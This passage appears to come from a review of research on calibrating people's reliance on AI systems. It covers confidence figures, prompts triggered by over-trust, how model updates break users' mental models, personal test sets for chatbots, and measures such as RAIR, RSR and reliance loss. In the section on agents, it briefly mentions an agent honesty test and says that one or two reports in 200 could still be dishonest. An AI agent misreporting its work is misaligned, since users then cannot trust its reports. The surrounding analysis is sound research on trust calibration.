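In the main experiment, 72 crowd workers predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they each made 40 predictions, first answering alone and then choosing between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them read, in one sentence, how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the AI's real accuracy.

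Showing people the AI's confidence figure calibrated their reliance on it. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the figure switched to its prediction more often than people who didn't. Below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less. People who could not see the figure switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The same pattern held when people had to hand the case over without seeing the AI's prediction.

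But accuracy did not improve. The AI alone was right on 75% of the cases, and the workers alone on 65%. Cases where the AI had low confidence were hard for people too, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. By the rule in the first section, the best policy was to follow the AI every time, so knowing its confidence could not raise the team's accuracy above 75%. When the AI's confidence was very high, people mostly agreed with it already, so showing them the figure could help little. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence figures to be more useful when the person and the AI make different mistakes.

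Their experiment also imposed two forcing steps on every participant: answering first, and waiting through a ten-second countdown before each submission. The countdowns took up nearly seven minutes of a half-hour session, so the results come from people who had more time to think than most users take.

A confidence figure can mislead users if it is often too high. Developers can correct the scores so that, for example, answers marked 90% are right nine times out of ten. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether this correction helps users. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 photographs of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12 of them. The AI's raw confidence averaged 88%, and the corrected figure averaged 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy.

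The correction made no significant difference to how people relied on the AI. With either percentage on the screen, people were no more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its stated confidence was high than when it was low. They were more likely to do so when the corrected figure appeared as a frequency, such as "in 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would really be benign." This fits Zhang and colleagues' result, which also used frequencies. But each version had only about a dozen users, and Cao and colleagues tested the link between confidence and switching within each group instead of comparing the groups directly, which makes the evidence weaker.

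None of the displays reduced over-reliance. When participants started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer 44% of the time with no confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences could easily be chance, as each rests on about 20 decisions. Part of the problem was the AI's confidence, which had raw scores of 94%, 82% and 64% on its three wrong answers. Before seeing the AI's answer, 86% of participants had been right about the photograph that received the 94% score, so following the AI's confidence would have led to worse results on that photograph.

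### Showing the system's record on similar cases

Another option is to estimate a system's accuracy from the mistakes it has made. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues did this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) for an AI that predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They labelled each person in the AI's training data by whether its prediction was right or wrong, then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate the two groups. Each final branch contains similar people, and the share of right predictions in that branch becomes the AI's estimated accuracy on anyone who lands there.

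On data with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the tree could tell them apart only 66% of the time. It also had 517 nodes, far too many to show to users. Users saw only one line, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", next to the overall accuracy of 80%. This line is a behaviour description that doesn't name the group, so users could act on it but could not easily learn from it which groups to be careful with.

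The study had 272 participants, who made 40 predictions each and found out after each one whether they were right.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence figure | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Both also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, so the case-by-case figures helped people combine their judgement with the AI's.

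Most of the gain came from less under-reliance. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar people had about twice the odds of following the AI when it was right. Their overall tendency to follow it when it was wrong did not change significantly, because low and high figures had opposite effects. When a wrong prediction came with a low figure, the odds of following it fell by about 40% with confidence figures and 45% with accuracy figures. When a wrong prediction came with a high figure, the odds rose to 2.8 times those of the comparison group with confidence figures and 1.9 times with accuracy figures.

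Behzad and colleagues conclude that the record on similar people calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not significant. The study was unlikely to find a large difference because the researchers had picked cases where both figures were above 80% or both were below it, so the tree could not reveal a mistake that the confidence figure hid. Since the confidence figure is also much easier to produce, this experiment gives developers little reason to build the tree as a live display. The tree might be more useful for finding failure patterns to describe in words.

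### Prompts only when trust seems wrong

Users may stop noticing a figure that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried a prompt that appears only when a person seems to trust a system too much. They define over-trust with two conditions:

$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}.$$

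Here $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the user's estimate of how often the system succeeds, and $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$ is their estimate of how often they would succeed themselves. $P_{\text{auto}}$ and $P_{\text{man}}$ are the true rates. Over-trust means the user thinks the system is better than they are when it is actually worse. Under-trust reverses both inequalities. The software can't measure what a user thinks, so when they choose to use the system, it infers that they think the system is better. Whether the system is actually worse has to be inferred from knowledge of the working conditions.

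Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could leave the inspection to the drone or look at the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy dropped to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed the drop. People who looked at the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time in the storm.

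Once people are better than the drone, the detection rule triggers a prompt if the user picks the drone and had also picked it on at least one of the previous two occasions. Someone who chooses drone, manual, drone gets a prompt, but someone who chooses drone, manual, manual, drone does not, because the rule excludes isolated lapses.

The 194 participants were randomly assigned one of four prompts or none, and 116 of them reached the 15th checkpoint in time.

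| Prompt | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People who had only the gauge kept using the drone, although it was now no more accurate than chance. Of the prompts, only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no prompt. Okamura and Yamada think it worked because it mentioned the choice, and they recommend prompts that point to what the user can do next.

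The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they were about as large as the change in behaviour should produce. With 63% manual inspections, expected accuracy is $0.63 \times 0.86 + 0.37 \times 0.50 \approx 0.73$, and with 22% it is about 0.58. On a separate measure, people were significantly better at telling damaged road from sound road with the written message than without a prompt.

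It is less clear that the timing made the difference, because no group saw the written message at every checkpoint in the storm. The wording alone may have been enough. The rule also works only if the developers already know that people outperform the drone in a storm. They could then tell users beforehand to inspect by hand in bad weather.

A user may also have a good reason to pick the system. Automatic inspection took about 10 seconds and manual inspection about 15, so some people may have used the drone to save time, not because they trusted it. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying $P_{\text{man}}$ by a factor below 1 for users who are busy with something else. With a factor of 0.5, the 86% would become 43%, which is below the drone's 50%, so no prompt would appear.

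*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed with a more gradual rule. The testbed subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, and displays a warning if the gap passes a threshold in either direction. If the user's trust is 0.9, the system's trustworthiness is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.2, the gap of 0.3 triggers a warning about over-trust. A lower threshold suits riskier work because it catches smaller gaps, but it also interrupts people more often.

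### When live support is worth the time

The X-ray example from the first section shows that where a step appears matters a lot. Suppose a clinician always follows the system and reads 77 of 100 scans correctly. Suppose a 30-second wait works as well as the forcing steps in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, correcting 19% of the wrong readings but making 5% of the right ones wrong. Nobody has tested whether those rates apply to radiology.

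| Where the wait appears | Time added | Change in correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scans | 50 minutes | +0.5 |
| The 60 adult scans | 30 minutes | −2.3 |
| The 40 children's scans | 20 minutes | +2.8 |

On adult scans, where the system is 95% accurate, the wait does more harm than good. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. But a developer who knows that the system does poorly on children's scans can do better than adding a wait. A clinician who learns to read those scans without the system gets 85 right, a gain of eight.

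Live support can add to that lesson if the clinician sometimes forgets it or doesn't notice that it applies. If the clinician sorts one scan in five wrongly, the total is about 80. Software that reads the patient's age from the record could bring it back to 85 by displaying "Child: read this one yourself", which takes only a glance to read. The woodpecker warnings in Cabrera and colleagues' study worked much like this. A user who already applies the rule gains nothing from the reminder, which may be one reason IntegrAI's live recommendations did not improve on its lessons.

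Stopping to think only takes time for users who are no better than the system on its weak cases, like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. For these users, a prompt should send the case to a specialist instead.

For errors that fit no lesson, such as the three misread adult scans, users need a check that tells right readings from wrong ones much better than a pause does. Comparing the scan with an earlier one of the same patient might work, if this is quicker than reading the scan from scratch.

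## Chatbots and agents with open-ended tasks and frequent updates

A scan-reading system does one job, and a warning about children's scans stays true until its developers change the system. Lessons are harder to write for general-purpose chatbots and for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Nobody can list all the tasks people bring to these systems, so nobody can test every kind and describe the ones they do badly. Developers also replace the systems so often that a lesson can be out of date within weeks.

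Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, reported in November that Google was still speeding up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. It replaced a model that Google had introduced on 1 October, so anyone who had spent October learning where that model failed had to start again in November. Google had already been releasing its cheaper models quickly before then, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) shows.

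One name can also cover several systems. Neon has four settings for how much it reasons before answering, and its performance depends partly on the software around it. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that the model scored 12.8% on a programming benchmark in one testing tool and 39.0% in Google's own. A lesson that is right for one product may therefore be wrong for another that uses the same model.

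### How people generalise from one answer

Without a list of strengths and weaknesses, users try a chatbot on a few things and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

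For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs for which they would. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so wrong answers seem to affect expectations more.

A survey of chatbot users found that some react strongly to a single mistake and others hardly at all. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (false but plausible outputs). About half said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss. One person who saw an example in the survey wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

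Users' guesses about what a model can do go wrong when its abilities don't go together the way a person's would. In Vafa and colleagues' data, Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not tell which of two actions was clearly wrong. Stringham and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they applied a rule about sociology to moral scenarios.

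A stronger model can give users worse results if they overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. If people use the first model only for arithmetic, every answer is right. If they conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of its answers are wrong.

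To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared eight of them. They combined each model's answers with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have, and scored each question as

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $b$ is the expected chance of a right answer, $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the total by the highest possible score. With $\alpha$ at 1, which suits someone who will use a model if it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569). With $\alpha$ at 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it had the worst (0.379).

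Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly, but the evidence for this is thin. Alpaca, a much smaller model than GPT-4, had the best score at the 99% level (0.392), and each score came from 500 sampled pairs, so its lead over GPT-4 could be chance. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how people rate a model's chance of correctly answering the questions it gets wrong, and they would have given both models a little over 60%. The score also doesn't account for how many questions a model gets wrong, and GPT-4 got fewer wrong.

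All eight models are now obsolete, but the method could still help developers decide what to teach users. The most useful lessons would cover pairs of tasks where success on the first leads people to expect success on the second, but the current model fails the second.

### What users read into a chatbot's wording

Users also judge each answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers.

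For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

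On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

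Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording that expressed the model's confidence helped more. In a second experiment, the models used phrases such as "I am not sure" to express low, medium or high confidence, and people's ratings followed the wording. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, those ratings were closer to the truth and better separated right from wrong answers.

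Participants' own answers did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects. When they changed a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that confidence figures improved people's reliance but not their accuracy.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedged answers reduce over-reliance. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects that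 were not statistically significant.

But the AI was wrong on half of the questions, and the hedges appeared at random on both right and wrong answers, so they worked like the general warnings described earlier. They may also have led participants to look for answers elsewhere, since they were free to use any source.

Small differences in wording also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

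| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, so each may be based on only about 25 judgements. Even so, few users would guess that "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" could differ so much. Users also can't assume that a chatbot's phrases match its accuracy, so to find out how far to trust "I'm fairly sure", they have to count how often that particular chatbot is right when it uses the phrase.

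### When an answer is always available

The first section mentioned one of the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong.

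In the experiments with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | How the AI's advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, recorded | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, recorded | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request, recorded | Yes | 21% | 2% |
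| 3 | On request, recorded | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, recorded, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the second experiment, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 for people with access and 29.6 for people without. Some people with access must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without the AI.

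Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less and ignore it more often, but they still relied on it far too much. In the third experiment, people with the AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without the AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent per question.

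With these payments, answering makes sense whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so someone who believed the chatbot was usually right was acting sensibly on a false belief. A behaviour description such as "this chatbot makes up small visual details of films" might have corrected that belief. Marcoccia and colleagues did not try this, and they list teaching people when language models fail as a question for later research.

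They also leave open whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. Stronger models they checked, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but one of the film questions correctly, so people would have lost much less accuracy with those models even if they had accepted answers just as readily.

### How an update can break a correct mental model

A user who has learned a system's weaknesses can lose accuracy when the system improves. In the X-ray example, the clinician follows the system on adult scans and reads children's scans without it. The table shows the effects of two hypothetical updates.

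| Version | Adult scans the system gets right (of 60) | Children's scans the system gets right (of 40) | System's total | Clinician using the old rule | Clinician using the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 20 | 77 | 85 | 85 |
| Update A | 48 | 38 | 86 | 76 | 86 |
| Update B | 57 | 32 | 89 | 85 | 89 |

Update A raises the system's total of correct readings by nine, but the clinician's total falls by nine because the update introduces new errors on adult scans, where the clinician has learned to trust the system. Update B introduces no new errors, so the clinician's old rule for when to trust the system works as well as before. But the system now reads children's scans better than the clinician does, and the clinician will miss out on four correct readings unless someone points this out.

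*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with the assembly-line game described earlier. Workers played 150 rounds, and after 75 the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, and their scores improved. For example, an AI that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. Other workers got an equally accurate update that failed on new kinds of object. They did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn again where the AI failed.

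The researchers measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}.$$

Update A scores at most 68/77, or 88%, because it misreads at least nine adult scans that the system used to read correctly. Scores can be much lower when real models are retrained. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but its compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

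Developers can reduce this problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to each user. Both studies used small prediction models, so it is uncertain how well the penalty would work for a chatbot. Users can't apply it themselves and still have to find out what an update changed.

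### A personal test set

Users can run a small set of their own tasks to check whether a new version now fails at something they rely on, which benchmark rankings in a release announcement don't show. This way, they also don't need to list everything a chatbot can do. The procedure below draws on the findings above, but the studies behind them did not test it.

1. Choose three or four kinds of task that matter, such as summarizing meetings or converting currencies in tables. Collect ten past examples of each, with answers that somebody has checked. Include a few that the system should decline because the information isn't there.
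2. Run them in the product and with the settings used for real work. Note which answers are right and how sure the chatbot sounds.
3. Decide what pass rate each kind of task needs before relying on the system for it.
4. After each update, run the same tasks again and list those that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
5. Write a short notice for everyone who uses the system, and delete old advice that no longer holds.

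The third step is to judge the system's accuracy separately from the consequences of a mistake. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants reported trusting ChatGPT's information completely when errors didn't matter and 70% to 80% when they did. Higher stakes don't make the chatbot less accurate, but users should check more of its work when errors matter.

Ten tasks are enough to show a large drop in accuracy but not a small one. If a system is right on 95% of tasks of one kind, it will fail at least two out of ten about 9% of the time by chance. If an update cuts its accuracy to 75%, two or more failures will occur 76% of the time, but if accuracy falls only to 90%, they will occur 26% of the time. When users test four kinds of task, about three runs in ten would raise a false alarm on at least one, so users should try another ten examples before they change a rule. They should also repeat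 some tasks on the same version, since chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

A notice could read: "This assistant has run a new version since Monday. It is better at finding dates in scanned contracts (10 of 10, up from 6). It is worse at converting currencies in tables (6 of 10, down from 10), so we recommend recalculating these yourself. We found no clear change in meeting summaries. We have not tested contracts in Spanish." Without the last sentence, readers might assume that the results for English contracts also apply to Spanish ones.

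Marking 40 answers takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. That is a lot for one person if updates arrive about every 16 days, as Google's did that autumn, but a team of 20 could share the work and spend four minutes each.

### Agents that carry out long tasks

The experiments by Vafa, Steyvers, Kim, Marcoccia and their colleagues all used short questions with one right answer. Someone who gives an agent a day's work has to judge a long result that may be only partly right, so these experiments don't show how people generalise from one finished project to the next. A verification button checks one answer, but an agent's report may contain dozens of claims.

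High rankings don't show users how much to trust a system either. Google reports that Neon ranked first on AutomationBench, a test of automated tasks, scoring 56.3%. The Free Press Journal reports a 99.2% pass rate on Google's internal test of agents' honesty. If that rate held for a user's own work, one or two reports in 200 would still be dishonest, and the user would not know which.

Small weaknesses matter more in long tasks because errors add up. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 37% of 100-step tasks this way, and an update that raised per-step accuracy to 99.5% would increase that to 61%. Real agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, so they may do better than this.

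It helps users a lot to know which of an agent's steps are weak. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable on 98 steps of a task but only 80% reliable on the other two, where it reads totals from scanned invoices. It will complete about 58% of such tasks correctly. If the user checks and corrects those two totals, the figure rises to about 91%. A useful behaviour description for an agent therefore states which kind of step fails and how to check it.

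Repeating ten day-long tasks after every update would be too expensive for most users. They could instead test short pieces of the work, such as reading 20 invoices, along with one or two complete tasks. For the complete tasks, they could check whether the agent finished, whether it got the facts right, whether it did anything nobody asked for, and whether its final report matched what it had done.

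Users who already review an agent's results can add to these tests with little extra work by keeping a log of real tasks. For each task, they need to record only the kind of work, the agent's version and the step where anything went wrong. But people mostly give an agent work they already expect it to do well, so the log will contain little about tasks they have wrongly ruled out. After each update, trying one of the tasks they have ruled out would show whether an old warning about it still holds.

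## Measuring whether a tool improved calibration

The maker of a calibration tool has to test users as well as the system, to find out whether people make better decisions with the tool than without it. A rise in trust can't show this, because people can trust one version of a system more even though they make worse decisions with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time showed them its answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of similar meals. The 65 people who saw both versions rated their trust at 3.68 out of 5 with the lists and 3.44 with the photographs. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and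 63% with the photographs.

### What the common measures miss

Trust ratings are easy to collect but a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. It also isn't always clear what the ratings measure. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study, ratings of trust and of expected accuracy overlapped almost completely.

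The other measures are easier to compare on one set of decisions. Suppose a user judges 100 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer. The user is right on 70 alone, and the system is right on 80.

| User's first answer | System's answer | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right on all 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | User switches to the right answer on 14 |
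| Right | Wrong | 10 | User keeps the right answer on 4 |

Agreement with the system is the share of final decisions that match its output, here 90%. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used agreement to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. But accepting a wrong output raises agreement as much as accepting a right one, and in 70 of these 100 cases the user had already reached the system's answer without its help.

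Team accuracy is 60 + 14 + 4 = 78%, slightly worse than the system's own 80%. Team accuracy matters most in practice, but it doesn't show how people reached it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its recommendations at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One tool leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right. Another leads them to follow 90%, including every wrong one. Both tools raise team accuracy to 60%, but the first makes people far too cautious and the second far too trusting. Stringham and colleagues also argue that team accuracy may not change even when users have learned where a system fails.

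For yes-or-no decisions, anyone can separate such cases from three figures that studies often publish. Schoeffer and colleagues' equations imply that

$$\text{right outputs accepted} = \frac{\text{agreement} + \text{system accuracy} + \text{team accuracy} - 100\%}{2},$$

with every term as a share of all cases. For the user above, this gives (90 + 80 + 78 − 100)/2 = 74%. The remaining 16 points of agreement must be wrong outputs that the user accepted.

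The system was wrong 20 times and the user accepted its answer in those 16 cases, so the over-reliance rate is 80%. This overstates the system's influence, because the user had made the same mistake alone in ten of the 16. Under-reliance looks rare, at six of 80 right outputs (7.5%), only because the user already agreed with 60 of the 80. It is also easy to improve either rate by making the other worse. A tool that stopped this user from relying on the system at all would cut over-reliance from 80% to 50% but raise under-reliance from 7.5% to 25%.

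Error-prediction accuracy measures the user's mental model directly, separately from skill at the task. It needs a baseline, because someone who knew nothing about this system could score 80% by always predicting success. Good predictions may also fail to carry over into decisions. In another of Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 experiments, 183 people were told each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, which in effect meant predicting its errors. They were right 64% of the time with both the lists and the photographs, yet the two differed by 15 points when people had to catch the AI's errors themselves. The researchers suggest that a prediction task makes people study the AI, while in a real decision they may not bother.

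### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose counting only the cases where the user and the system first disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often users who started out wrong switch to the system's right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often users who started out right keep their answer when the system is wrong. For the user above,

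$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{14}{20} = 0.70, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40.$$

A tool that only makes people follow the system more will raise the first number and lower the second, and one that makes them more suspicious of all its output will do the reverse. The table compares two such tools with one that teaches the user when to follow the system.

| Measure | Before | Raises all reliance | Lowers all reliance | Teaches when to rely |
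|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right switches (of 20) | 14 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Right answers kept (of 10) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| RAIR + RSR | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Agreement | 90% | 93% | 84% | 89% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Team accuracy | 78% | 79% | 76% | 83% |

The first tool would look like a small success if a study reported only team accuracy, and so would the second if the study reported only over-reliance. The third tool is the only good one, but it barely changes agreement.

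The sum of the two numbers is a quick check. Someone who switches at random with probability $q$ has a RAIR of $q$ and an RSR of $1-q$, which add up to 1. The user's 1.10 is therefore only slightly better than chance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a more formal version from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong ($d'$) from the general tendency to reject advice ($c$). For yes-or-no decisions,

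$$d' = z(\text{RAIR}) - z(1-\text{RSR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{RAIR}) + z(1-\text{RSR})\right],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The user's $d'$ starts at 0.27. It stays between 0.25 and 0.32 with the first two tools and rises to 1.37 with the third. The value of $c$ starts at −0.39, which means that the user leans towards accepting advice.

Most people rely too little on advice, at least when they already have an answer. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates add up to 1.14, and chance would give 1, so people were slightly better than chance at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and mostly kept their first answer.

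The sum also leads to a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI, and showed half of the participants highlighted words to explain the advice. Without highlights, RAIR was 0.30 and RSR was 0.72. The sum of about 1 suggests that people kept their own answers about 70% of the time whether the AI was right or wrong, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Highlights raised RAIR to 0.39, while RSR slipped to 0.69, not a significant change. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI. They may be right, but the test was too imprecise to show it, because the margin of error on the change in RSR runs from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about five, and a fall of nine would have cancelled out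 the gain in RAIR.

Other studies found changes in both measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that marked important features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite pattern in an experiment with 126 people. Explanations alongside confidence scores led people to keep more of their own correct answers but follow less of the AI's correct advice.

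RAIR and RSR require users to commit to an answer before they see the system's, which is itself a forcing step and may make them more careful than usual. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no first answer, and that people may cling to one they have given. Where a first answer would be unrealistic, Berger and colleagues estimate how often people switch by comparing the decisions of people with and without the AI on the same cases. Both measures also leave out cases where the user and the system make the same mistake, so they don't measure any benefit from a tool that prompts people to recheck answers they agree with.

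No one should expect RAIR and RSR to both reach 1, because knowing the kind of case doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong. In the X-ray example, a clinician who perfectly follows the rule about children's scans has a RAIR of 0.74 and an RSR of 0.87, if the clinician and the system make mistakes independently.

### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

In the 100-case example, the user followed the system on 20 of the 30 disagreements (14 rightly and six wrongly). The system was right on exactly 20 of them, so the amount of reliance was perfect, yet the user still got 12 of the 30 wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems:

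$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}.$$

$B$ is the score people actually achieve, and $R$ is the best possible score from choosing between the person's answer and the system's on each case. $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the system exactly as often as these people do. $\Delta$ is how much $R$ exceeds the score of the person or the system working alone, whichever is better. If every error were recognisable, $R$ and $R^m$ would both be 90 in the example and $\Delta$ would be 10. Reliance loss would then be zero and discrimination loss would be (90 − 78)/10 = 1.2. A total above 1 means the user would have done better by always following the system. Nobody can recognise every error, so a realistic $R$ would be lower than 90.

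The two losses call for different tools. Someone who follows a system too much or too little might need to know only its average accuracy and their own, while someone who follows it on the wrong cases needs to know where it tends to fail. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Bansal and others, who had suggested that AI explanations failed to help people with law-school admission questions because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

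### What a review of 22 studies found

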